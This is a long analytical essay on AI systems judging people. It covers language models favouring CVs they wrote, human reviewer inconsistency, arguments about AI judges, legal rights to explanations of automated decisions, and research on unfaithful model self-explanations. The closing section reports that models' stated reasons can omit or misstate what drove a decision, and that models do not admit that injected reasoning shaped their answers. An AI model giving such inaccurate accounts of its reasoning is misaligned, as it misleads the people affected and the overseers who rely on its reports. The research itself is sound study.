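Language models can disadvantage job applicants by favouring CVs that the models wrote themselves, a bias that no audit of race or gender would find. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common, and had several language models produce their own versions. Each model then compared its version with the human one. After controlling for quality, the major models still strongly favoured their own versions, with a measured bias of between 67% and 82%.

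The team then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the screening model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, so Dana, who is applying to run a payroll, might benefit from finding out which model the employer uses.

Models were less consistent in preferring their own CVs to those written by other models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, strongly favoured CVs it had written over Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o showed no steady preference for its own. The bias probably arises because a model responds to features of its own style, since earlier research linked the bias to how well models recognise their own text.

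Two simple measures reduced the bias against human-written CVs by between 17% and 63%, so a good deal remained. One was to tell the model to ignore where a CV came from and judge only its content. The other was to let several models vote, including smaller ones that are worse at recognising their own writing. Venkatasubramanian was scornful of this sort of fix, and one of his slides shows researchers telling a model that it "really really" mustn't discriminate. An instruction did help in this case, but researchers could find out how much only by testing it.

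All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the experiment still illustrates his point about inputs. An employer that validated a screening model on CVs from 2022 would have tested it mostly on human writing, and the results might not hold once half the applicants were using a chatbot. A foster care model whose inputs are counts and dates is less exposed to this problem, because those inputs have no writing style for a chatbot to change.

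### Are human judges any better?

Human judges are inconsistent too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

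The committees would have agreed on many papers by chance, because both rejected most of them. They accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had chosen by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so careful reading removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. For authors, the more important figure is that the other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers one committee accepted. At that rate, two and a half places on a five-person shortlist would differ, compared with 0.9 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.5 for GPT-6 Luna.

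The committees' choices became more arbitrary as they became more selective. Across all the pairs, one set of committees picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. The shortlists in the CV audit included about one candidate in ten, which is more selective than the conference as a whole, so human panels choosing at that rate might do even worse than 50.6%.

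The conference compared different groups of people, while the audit compared each model with itself, so the results do not show that the GPT-6 models are more consistent than people. A closer comparison would require either the same recruiter to reread the same CVs after forgetting them, to match the audit, or two different models to draw up shortlists, to match the conference. The audit also compared each run with an average that included that run, which makes agreement look higher, and research papers may be harder to rank than CVs. A fair comparison would give people and models the same CVs, criteria and number of places, and repeat the exercise in the same way for both.

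It would also need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the human judges. If models are scored on agreement with recruiters, the recruiters are correct by definition, and a model that corrected their prejudices would score lower for doing so. Castleman and colleagues therefore constructed pairs in which one candidate was known to be better, instead of relying on human ratings. Recruiters could judge the same pairs.

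A test that compares a model with people should use the human process that the model would replace. Almost every NeurIPS paper had at least three reviewers, who could discuss it with each other and read the authors' reply. An employer with 400 applications may have one recruiter who spends a minute on each, and the fair comparison is with her. If the employer would average five runs of the model, the test should do that too.

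There is strong evidence that human employers are biased. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 field experiments in which Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer. The models' 6% penalty for disability is smaller, but the percentages aren't quite comparable because the models had to choose one of two candidates on paper, while an employer can call both or neither. A popular model can also repeat the same penalty at every company that uses it, whereas human prejudice varies among employers.

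### Bar, validation or decision models?

These findings don't justify barring generative models from evaluating people, because the human figures suggest that human evaluators are often no better. But the findings undermine any claim that a model is fit for the purpose because it is advanced or has done well at something else. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol costs far more to run than Jev but was no better at telling suitable CVs from unsuitable ones.

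Regulators could steer employers towards decision models instead. Ul Haq and colleagues support using one such model, Jev, for large-scale screening, subject to fairness audits and human oversight. It was much steadier than the generative models and at least 24 times faster, and its biases were easier to measure. But this is a single audit with 11 job descriptions. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 early papers, nearly all written within nine days of a product release, and found clear gains in efficiency but no general advantage in accuracy. How far users could trust the models' probabilities depended on the task.

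A rule that preferred decision models as a class would also allow Laya, which is perfectly consistent but hardly better than guessing. Consistency also hurts some applicants. If Jev wrongly ranks someone sixth, she will miss the shortlist in almost every run, while with Luna she would sometimes make it. Regulators would do better to limit how much any system's results may vary, whatever its type. A generative model could then qualify if the employer averaged the results of enough runs.

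The findings best support validating models for each task, which is close to what Venkatasubramanian recommends. The bias of OpenAI's models changed direction between 2023 and 2024 and had faded by 2026, so a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. An employer would have to fix the model version, the prompt and the scoring formula, then score a sample of its own applications several times. It would also have to test counterfactual CVs that vary hobbies and disability as well as names, compare AI-written with human-written applications, and repeat all this after every update. Large employers could manage that, but a small firm would probably have to rely on tests by the vendor, which has an interest in good results.

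Regulators would also have to set a pass mark, which could make a validation requirement close to a ban. At the threshold the researchers chose for it, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of the suitable CVs. Jev and GPT-6 Luna missed over 40%. If an employer had to show that its system rarely rejects suitable people, none of these models would pass on this evidence. Some might still pass for a narrower task, such as checking whether an applicant has a payroll qualification.

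## Would a bar be justified if AI judged as well as people?

Suppose a model judged as well as the best people doing the same job, so that its errors no longer justified a bar. Three invented cases help show which other reasons for a bar would still hold.

- A woman has admitted stealing £9,000 from her employer to pay for her mother's care. The court can give her anything from a community sentence to two years in prison.
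- A student has written a history essay in a national exam, and someone or something has to mark it out of 25.
- A camera has recorded a car in a parking bay for 74 minutes. The limit is 60, and the fine is the same for everyone who exceeds it.

Judging "as well as people" means something different in each case. A model is right about the fine if the car stayed too long. For the essay, the best available test is whether the model agrees with senior examiners, who sometimes disagree with each other. There may be no correct length for the prison sentence. One careful judge might choose nine months and another fifteen, and nothing that happens later will prove either right.

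### Responsibility

Someone must answer for a verdict, which means defending it when challenged and facing consequences if it was wrong. A model can't do this. A court could retrain it or switch it off, but the model has no job or reputation to lose. On this argument, a model should not give verdicts.

Responsibility alone doesn't justify a bar here, just as it didn't justify Kerala's. The head of a city's parking department can answer for 10,000 fines she has never seen, because she chose the cameras, can order refunds and can lose her job. So the premises support only requiring a named person with power over the outcome. Such a person may have that power formally but not in practice, a problem Green (2021) raises in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

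The case for a bar is stronger if only someone who has weighed the case can answer for the verdict. That is plausible for sentencing. If the woman asks why she got fifteen months and not nine, a judge who replies that the system is usually reliable hasn't justified the extra six months. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) goes further, arguing that even an accurate AI judge would not base its output on the reasons a valid judgment needs. A human judge would then have to supply those reasons herself, but she could do that after reading a model's analysis, so even this argument doesn't require an outright bar.

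### Reciprocity

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*: in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a thief today could face a theft charge next year, in front of a similar jury. This makes a trial a form of self-rule, because citizens apply to each other the rules they live under. A model can't stand trial or go to prison, so they argue that it shouldn't convict anyone, however accurate it is.

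Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) accepts that human judges must be subject to judgment themselves, but only because this serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Restraint could be one of those ends, since a judge who knew he could never face trial might treat defendants harshly or go easy on people like himself. A model has no interests of its own to protect, although the people who built it do.

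In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that democratic values favour automation. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" have a little of this power, and so does a judge with a wide choice of sentences. An automated system has no will or moods, and nobody can improve their chances by deferring to it.

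One objection is that the system carries out the will of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram agree that this is true of a bank that writes its own lending algorithm and lets nobody contest the results. In their view, automation makes people freer only if elected representatives or their delegates introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. Few existing systems would meet all these conditions. Sparks and Jayaram also concede that relationships with those in power may have a value that their theory leaves out.

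Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have since argued, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that mercy would be lost. They think judges who could be in the defendant's place are more able to show mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, gives as a reason that legal rules can't fully explain mercy, because it is undeserved by definition, while justice concerns what people deserve.

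The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of receiving it can't justify a right to a human judge. But this doesn't necessarily count against a bar on AI judges, because a country could decide to keep room for mercy in its courts without entitling any defendant to it.

### Respect

People may also want to be heard by someone who can understand them. A judge with elderly parents has some idea why the woman stole. A model could write a perceptive paragraph about it, but it has never had a mother or been short of money. If the state owes people a hearing by someone who can understand their lives, and a model can't, then the model's sentence wrongs the woman even if a good judge would have chosen the same one. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations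 that algorithms can't yet handle and may never be able to. They also argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision.

Huq doubts that human decision makers are so respectful in practice. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may hear about a person's failings in public, dislike her, and decide her case in minutes. A machine might spare her this. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision maker may be a habit, and that our children will find machine decisions ordinary.

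Huq offers these only as possibilities, and Woebot is weak evidence because its users chose it and it couldn't send them to prison. But he shows that people may differ about which treatment is respectful. A benefits claimant might prefer a machine because she would rather not tell a stranger about her debts, and an outright bar would deny her that choice. A right to ask for a person would let her use the machine and let someone who wants to be heard choose a person instead.

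Huq has less to say against a more political version of the argument, in which a state earns its citizens' obedience by letting them take part in decisions about them. He admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response, but he doesn't find the idea convincing.

### Discretion

Some laws specify exactly what people must do, while others leave much of this for whoever applies them to decide. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive reasonably". Suppose the law tells judges to be more lenient towards thieves with "exceptional" family duties. A judge who decides that caring for a dying parent is exceptional helps settle what the word means in later cases. Until a judge decides, there may be no right answer for a model to find, so greater accuracy wouldn't help. If only the people who live under a law should develop it, a model shouldn't make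 such decisions.

In Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, a speaker named Forrest said that the moral code behind the law comes from rules people have agreed on over time. She worried that a model designed to follow human values could drift away from them.

Huq accepts much of this. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future. One reason is that the systems he discusses need a fully specified goal, whereas public law usually has several goals at once. A modern language model doesn't need its goal specified so precisely, and would readily produce an answer if asked whether a family duty was exceptional. But this ability doesn't give it the authority to settle what the law means.

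The best reply is that most cases don't raise new questions. Huq points out that after officials have applied a standard hundreds or thousands of times, their decisions may settle into predictable sub-rules, which a model could follow. Sparks and Jayaram would welcome this, because it leaves less to an official's will. The discretion argument would then apply only to unusual cases. But someone would still have to notice that a case was unusual, and a model trained on earlier cases might treat it like the nearest familiar one.

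### Huq's case for better machines

Huq argues mainly against the right to have a person decide after a machine has classified someone, as in GDPR Article 22. His argument also seriously challenges an outright bar, which would exclude the machine's contribution altogether.

Huq argues that one person catching an automated error doesn't show that human review makes a system better overall. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it, which seems to favour human review. But reviewers also overturn correct decisions, he says, and those cases don't get publicised.

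His evidence comes mostly from criminal justice. US federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm, and judges had to follow them until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, and one study found that being assigned to a harsh judge could add six months to a sentence. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. When probation officers overrode risk assessment tools, accuracy fell.

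Huq acknowledges that disparities between judges don't prove that a sentencing system is flawed, because deciding which differences are unjustified requires a view of why we punish. The probation studies concern predictions that can be checked later, such as whether someone will reoffend, so they don't show whether judges or machines choose better punishments.

Appeals raise the same problem. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that most appeals against grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Appeals like these could increase the number of errors. Suppose a model marks an exam and 300 students appeal to human reviewers, who correct 80% of the marks that were too low but also raise 25% of the marks that were right. If 100 of the students had marks that were too low, the reviewers correct 80 marks and wrongly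 raise 50, leaving 30 fewer errors. If only 40 did, they correct 32 and wrongly raise 65, leaving 33 more errors. At these rates, appeals reduce errors only if more than about 24% of the students who appeal had marks that were too low.

So Huq would fix the system rather than individual results. If a background check confuses people with similar names, correcting the data helps everyone the check would have wrongly flagged, including those who would never have complained. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. He leaves open how it should meet the requirements of due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a demand for better decisions, whether people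 or machines make them.

His proposal is persuasive where we can independently check whether a decision was correct. It would work well for parking fines and less well for essay grades, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a criminal sentence. One person would also find it difficult to enforce. Catherine Taylor could prove that she wasn't the person in the records, but she would need data about thousands of strangers to show that the whole system was badly calibrated.

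### Who would pay for a bar?

If a model were more accurate than people, a bar would hurt the people whom human decisions harm, though nobody could name them in advance. Some would be defendants or job applicants who face prejudice. Others would have no part in the decision, such as people attacked by a defendant whom a judge released. Huq cites a study of people charged with domestic violence, which estimated that letting a model decide whom to release could halve the rate of repeat offending, from 20% to 10%.

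Similarly, in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human judgement, which found far fewer. People may have good reasons to distrust a machine, but acting on that distrust can leave them much worse off.

A bar can also cause delay. If a court hears 15 bail applications a day and 600 people are waiting in custody, the last of them will wait 40 working days, or eight weeks. A model could decide all 600 applications in an afternoon. The court could also appoint more judges, so a bar makes delay inevitable only if nobody will pay for them.

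A compromise would be to let a model release people but allow only a judge to keep anyone in custody. This would shorten the queue. Huq objects to this sort of asymmetry too, because some of the people judges then released would commit serious crimes. If judges were much less accurate than the model, the detainee's right to a human decision would harm other people.

### The sentence, the essay and the fine

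The four arguments don't apply equally to all three cases.

| Argument | Criminal sentence | Marked essay | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A judge needs her own reasons for the sentence | A senior examiner can answer for marks she has checked | An official can answer for the cameras |
| Reciprocity | Strong, because citizens are punishing a fellow citizen | Weak, because few people see marking as self-rule | Very weak |
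| Respect | Strong, because the woman has a life to explain | Moderate, because nobody hears the student but someone should understand her essay | Weak unless the driver has an excuse |
| Discretion | Strong | Strong only for answers the marking criteria didn't foresee | None if the rule counts only minutes |
| What follows | A judge must decide, and a bar is arguable | A named examiner | A named official |

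Together the arguments make a good case that a judge should choose the woman's sentence. As in Kerala, they justify an outright bar only if seeing a model's proposal would stop the judge from thinking for herself. If it wouldn't, a rule against relying solely on the model would be enough. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took roughly this approach in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Under such a rule, the woman's sentence would still depend partly on which judge she gets. Guidelines could narrow the range of sentences, but they would also leave less room for mercy.

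Whether the essay needs human judgement depends on what the student wrote. If she gives a standard account of the causes of a war, an accurate model can apply the marking criteria as well as an examiner. If she argues that the question rests on a false assumption, somebody has to decide how much credit that deserves, and the decision may affect how others mark similar essays. Even without a bar, an exam board could have examiners read the unusual essays and check a sample of the rest, with one named examiner answering for the results. Students might still want a human to read every essay, as Ofqual believes they do. That is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't show that machine marking wrongs them.

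The parking fine gives the least support to a bar, but it shows that accuracy alone doesn't justify using a machine. Suppose 90% of the cars that park on a certain street overstay. A council could fine every car there without checking the time and be right 90% of the time. But drivers would then have no reason to leave on time, because they would be fined either way. Huq discusses this problem using philosophers' work on statistical evidence. A time-stamped photograph avoids the problem because it would have been different if the driver had left earlier. The council can therefore use a machine, provided that the fine depends on what the driver did.

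Now suppose she overstayed because her passenger had collapsed. If the fine depends only on how long she stayed, she must pay it even if a sympathetic official decides her case. If the law allows a "reasonable excuse", someone has to decide what is reasonable. The council could let the cameras issue the fines and have an official read the letters from drivers who think they had a reasonable excuse.

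## What must an explanation of a decision achieve?

A driver fined for overstaying can see from the photograph why she has to pay. Someone whom a bank refuses a loan usually can't work out the reason for herself. She might want an explanation for any of five purposes:

- Understanding the outcome means knowing which facts about her led to the refusal.
- Contesting an error means finding a wrong fact or a misapplied rule, so that the bank has to correct it.
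- Changing her situation means learning what she could do to get a different answer next time.
- Exposing unlawful grounds means finding out whether the bank relied, openly or indirectly, on something the law forbids, such as ethnic origin.
- Fixing responsibility means identifying who chose the rule, who applied it and who can reverse the result.

### One refused loan

Suppose Leila applies for a loan to buy a used car. The bank gives points for four factors and lends to anyone who scores at least 200. She scores 150.

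| Factor | Leila's points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 25 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Income | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| Existing debts | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 201 | 225 |

If the bank tells her only that she scored 150 and needed 200, she knows she fell short but not why. If it adds "missed payments" and "length of residence", she understands the outcome much better and may be able to contest it. Perhaps she has never missed a payment, and the bank has confused her with a previous tenant at her address. With a clean record she would get 80 points for that factor and 205 in total, which is enough for the loan.

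If the record is right, the same two reasons don't help her much. She can't undo a missed payment, and she doesn't know how long she would have to stay at her address. Suppose the most anyone can get for length of residence is 45 points. Even that would bring her score only to 180, so she could wait for years and be refused again. To help her change her situation, the bank would have to describe a set of changes that would bring her score to 200.

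Leila also can't tell from these reasons whether the bank discriminates. Counting length of residence may disadvantage recent immigrants, but she would need to know how often the bank refuses them compared with other people. If the bank bought its scoring system from another company, she may not know which of the two can correct her record, or which chose to count length of residence.

### The dispute over the GDPR

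Lawyers have argued about how much of this the GDPR entitles people to know. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in the preamble but not in Article 22, and the preamble helps courts interpret the law without creating rights of its own. Articles 13 to 15 do require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that these provisions create only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. An earlier draft of the law included a right to have specific decisions explained, and they inferred that lawmakers dropped it on purpose. On this reading, the bank would have to tell Leila that it scores four factors, but not that missed payments lowered her score the most.

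Selbst and Powles, in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They wanted courts to read the articles according to their function. The information people receive should at least let them use their other rights under the GDPR and human rights law. Leila, for example, has a right to contest a solely automated refusal, but she can't do so effectively without knowing what to contest.

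The drafting history is good evidence of what lawmakers intended. But the narrow reading would give people a right to contest decisions and little idea how to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the safeguards. *Automated decisions based on profiling* (2018), an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, supported the wider reading but argued that both sides had overlooked the GDPR's separate requirement of accountability.

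### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the court in Vienna that heard her case, the score the agency disclosed showed that her credit was very good, so she couldn't understand the outcome.

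Another Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough. The agency provided nothing more, and the city authority that had to enforce the ruling accepted this. CK went back to court, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

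The Court of Justice held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it produced. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The agency therefore had to give her a concise explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the aim as letting the person "understand and challenge" the decision.

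The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Leila's bank could write that she would have scored 205 if she had missed no payments. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* because legal and technical barriers make it hard to explain how a complex system works internally.

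A counterfactual can help someone contest an error even if it doesn't help her change her situation. The Vienna expert gave date of birth and sex as examples of data the agency might have used. If CK learned that she would have passed had she been ten years older, or a man, that wouldn't help her reapply, but she could take it to a lawyer because it might be evidence of discrimination.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. So Leila's bank couldn't refuse to explain just by calling its formula secret, but she might never see the formula.

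The ruling leaves CK with less power to check the explanation than the expert had proposed. She can demand her own data and check that it is correct, but the Court didn't say that she is also entitled to the list of other scores. If the agency described its procedure wrongly, she might need an authority or a judge to discover the error.

### When a person makes the final decision

CK's right applies to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer had considered Leila's score alongside the rest of her file and then refused her, the GDPR might not entitle her to the same explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even if a person makes them.

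*Article 86*, in the consolidated text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets the affected person ask the deployer (the organisation that used the system) to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leila could learn whether the loan officer treated the score as one consideration among several or simply followed it. That helps establish who is responsible, and the bank has to answer even if another company built the system.

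The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the article therefore matters only when the GDPR's right to explanation is unavailable. Under the Act's original timetable, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right was to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended parts of the Act.

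It is also unclear how detailed the "main elements" must be. A bank might argue that "credit score and income" is enough. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). That would require an explanation closer to the one the Court of Justice demanded for CK.

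### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have long had to give rejected applicants reasons. In 1976 a Senate committee supported this duty because applicants would learn where their credit was weak, and those refused because of wrong information could correct it. Regulation B, which implements the duty, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

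*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason. If software scored an application and a person then refused it, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If neither stage alone decided the outcome, they must come from both. The commentary sets no required number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

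Lenders still have some choice about which reasons to report. Under the commentary, a lender may report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. For Leila, these are missed payments (30 points below) and length of residence (20). The lender may instead compare her with all applicants, in which case the two largest gaps are missed payments (35) and income (25). If it reported two reasons, missed payments would be one of them under either method, but the other would be length of residence or income, depending on the method, even though her score would be the same. Both lists would be accurate, but she might respond to them very differently.

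The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Leila could guess what that means, but "age of automobile", another of the commentary's examples, would be harder because she might not know whether the lender prefers newer or older cars. Regulation B is therefore better at helping people find errors than at helping them change their situation, though Congress intended both.

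In June 2022 the CFPB applied the regulation to complex models, warning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one about how lenders should use its sample forms. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position is that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

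The regulation and its commentary still apply, and neither makes an exception for complex models, but the bureau is now less likely to enforce the duty in the way the circular described. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's notice, which says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Private lawyers can still rely on them, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, has published advice on using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

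### France makes explanation a condition of use

The rules above mostly require an explanation after a decision. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, considered whether public authorities may rely on an algorithm at all if they can't explain it. A group of senators had challenged a law that let authorities use an algorithm alone to make decisions about individuals. The senators argued that officials would give up their judgement, and that if an algorithm could rewrite its own rules, the authorities wouldn't know which rules they had applied.

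The court upheld the law because the law set conditions on using algorithms. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and describe the algorithm's main characteristics to anyone affected who asks. People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it reconsiders the case. The algorithm may not process sensitive data. The authority must also have enough control over the algorithm, including any changes to it, to explain in detail and in an intelligible form how it was applied to the person.

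The court concluded from this last requirement that an authority can't base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Authorities may still use such an algorithm to assist an official, and the ruling doesn't cover private companies such as Leila's bank.

The court treated secrecy more strictly than the Court of Justice later did. If a French authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. In CK's case, the Court of Justice let a judge look at the secret and decide how much to disclose, while the company kept using its system.

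It is less obvious how the French rule applies to a modern language model. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, so the prohibition wouldn't cover it. But the court also assumed that the algorithm would follow rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance. An authority that asked a language model to decide which families deserved emergency housing would struggle to show that it had defined the criteria, and it would still have to explain in detail how the model had handled each family's case.

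### Do people have a moral claim to reasons?

A parliament could repeal any of these rules, but doing so might wrong the people they protect. Leila needs a loan and has no say in how banks score her. Knowing the criteria would let her plan around them or object to them. A bank that withholds them has power over her while denying her any sensible way to respond. Even if the bank judged her risk correctly, she would have good reason to want to know what would change its decision. BEUC adds that companies escape scrutiny when nobody can see why they made a decision.

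The main objection is that explanations leave it to the person harmed to seek a correction. Edwards and Veale (2018) observe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. Suppose the error in Leila's file affects 1,000 applicants. If 100 of them ask for reasons and 40 of those complain, the bank may correct 40 files and leave 960 people without loans they should have had. The people who don't complain may well be those with the least time or confidence. If an inspector had the data corrected, as Huq would prefer, all 1,000 would benefit.

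This is a good reason not to rely on explanations alone, but a weaker reason to withhold them, because complaints from people like Leila may alert an inspector to the faulty data. An inspection also wouldn't tell her how to qualify for a loan if her record turned out to be correct.

### What each purpose requires

The table shows what an explanation must provide for each purpose, and how much it would help Leila if the bank gave "length of residence" as its only reason.

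| Purpose | What must be true of the explanation | Is "length of residence" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the outcome | It identifies the factors that mattered most, in words she can follow | No, because missed payments mattered more |
| Contesting an error | It also gives the facts the bank used about her, in time for her to challenge them | No, because she can't see how long the bank thinks she has lived there |
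| Changing her situation | It describes changes that she can make and that would be enough, under criteria that will still apply when she returns | No, because even the maximum for this factor leaves her at 180 |
| Exposing unlawful grounds | It leaves out no important factor, and someone can compare results for different groups | No, though it may give a regulator a reason to investigate |
| Fixing responsibility | It names who chose the criteria, who applied them and who can reverse the decision | No |

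No single letter could do all this well. Leila needs something short, while an investigator looking for discrimination needs records of thousands of decisions, which the bank couldn't send Leila without exposing other people's data. The bank would do better to give her the main reasons, her own data and a person to contact, and let a regulator examine the rest.

Inaccuracy is a bigger problem than length. If the bank blamed Leila's income when missed payments had lowered her score far more, she might spend a year looking for a better-paid job and never discover that her file contained someone else's debts. A false explanation could also hide discrimination behind an acceptable reason. A named manager could still be held responsible for the refusal, but might defend it by repeating the same false reason. A bank that asks a language model to write its explanations therefore has to know whether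 they report what affected the decision.

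## Does a model's explanation report what moved its decision?

Suppose Leila's bank replaces its points table with a language model. The model reads her application, refuses the loan and writes that she has missed payments and that her debts are high for her income. This self-explanation could be wrong in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that didn't. The model's explanation is incomplete if Leila's short time at her address also counted against her, and unsound if her debts made no difference. A more faithful explanation has fewer faults of either kind. Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, in effect forbids both.

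With the points table, anyone at the bank could check the letter against Leila's points. A language model has no such table, and it has learned from so much writing about credit that it can produce a convincing letter for almost any application. Its refusals are likely to mention missed payments whether or not they mattered in the case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models generate explanations by the same process they use to make predictions, without access to information about how they made the prediction. People also misreport their own reasons, but that doesn't make the letter more useful to Leila.

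### Reasons written before and after the decision

The bank can ask the model to give its reasons before or after deciding. When the model reasons in writing first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, each word becomes part of the text from which it computes its decision, so the reasoning can affect the outcome. An explanation written after the decision can't have caused it, although it may still describe the cause correctly.

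Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this question on three open models. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted an instruction to leave him out into the model's own reasoning, with either a mild justification (political propagandists had misused his name) or an absurd one (the model hated humans). Across 50 such questions, this change to the written reasoning reduced the share of lists with the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the justification.

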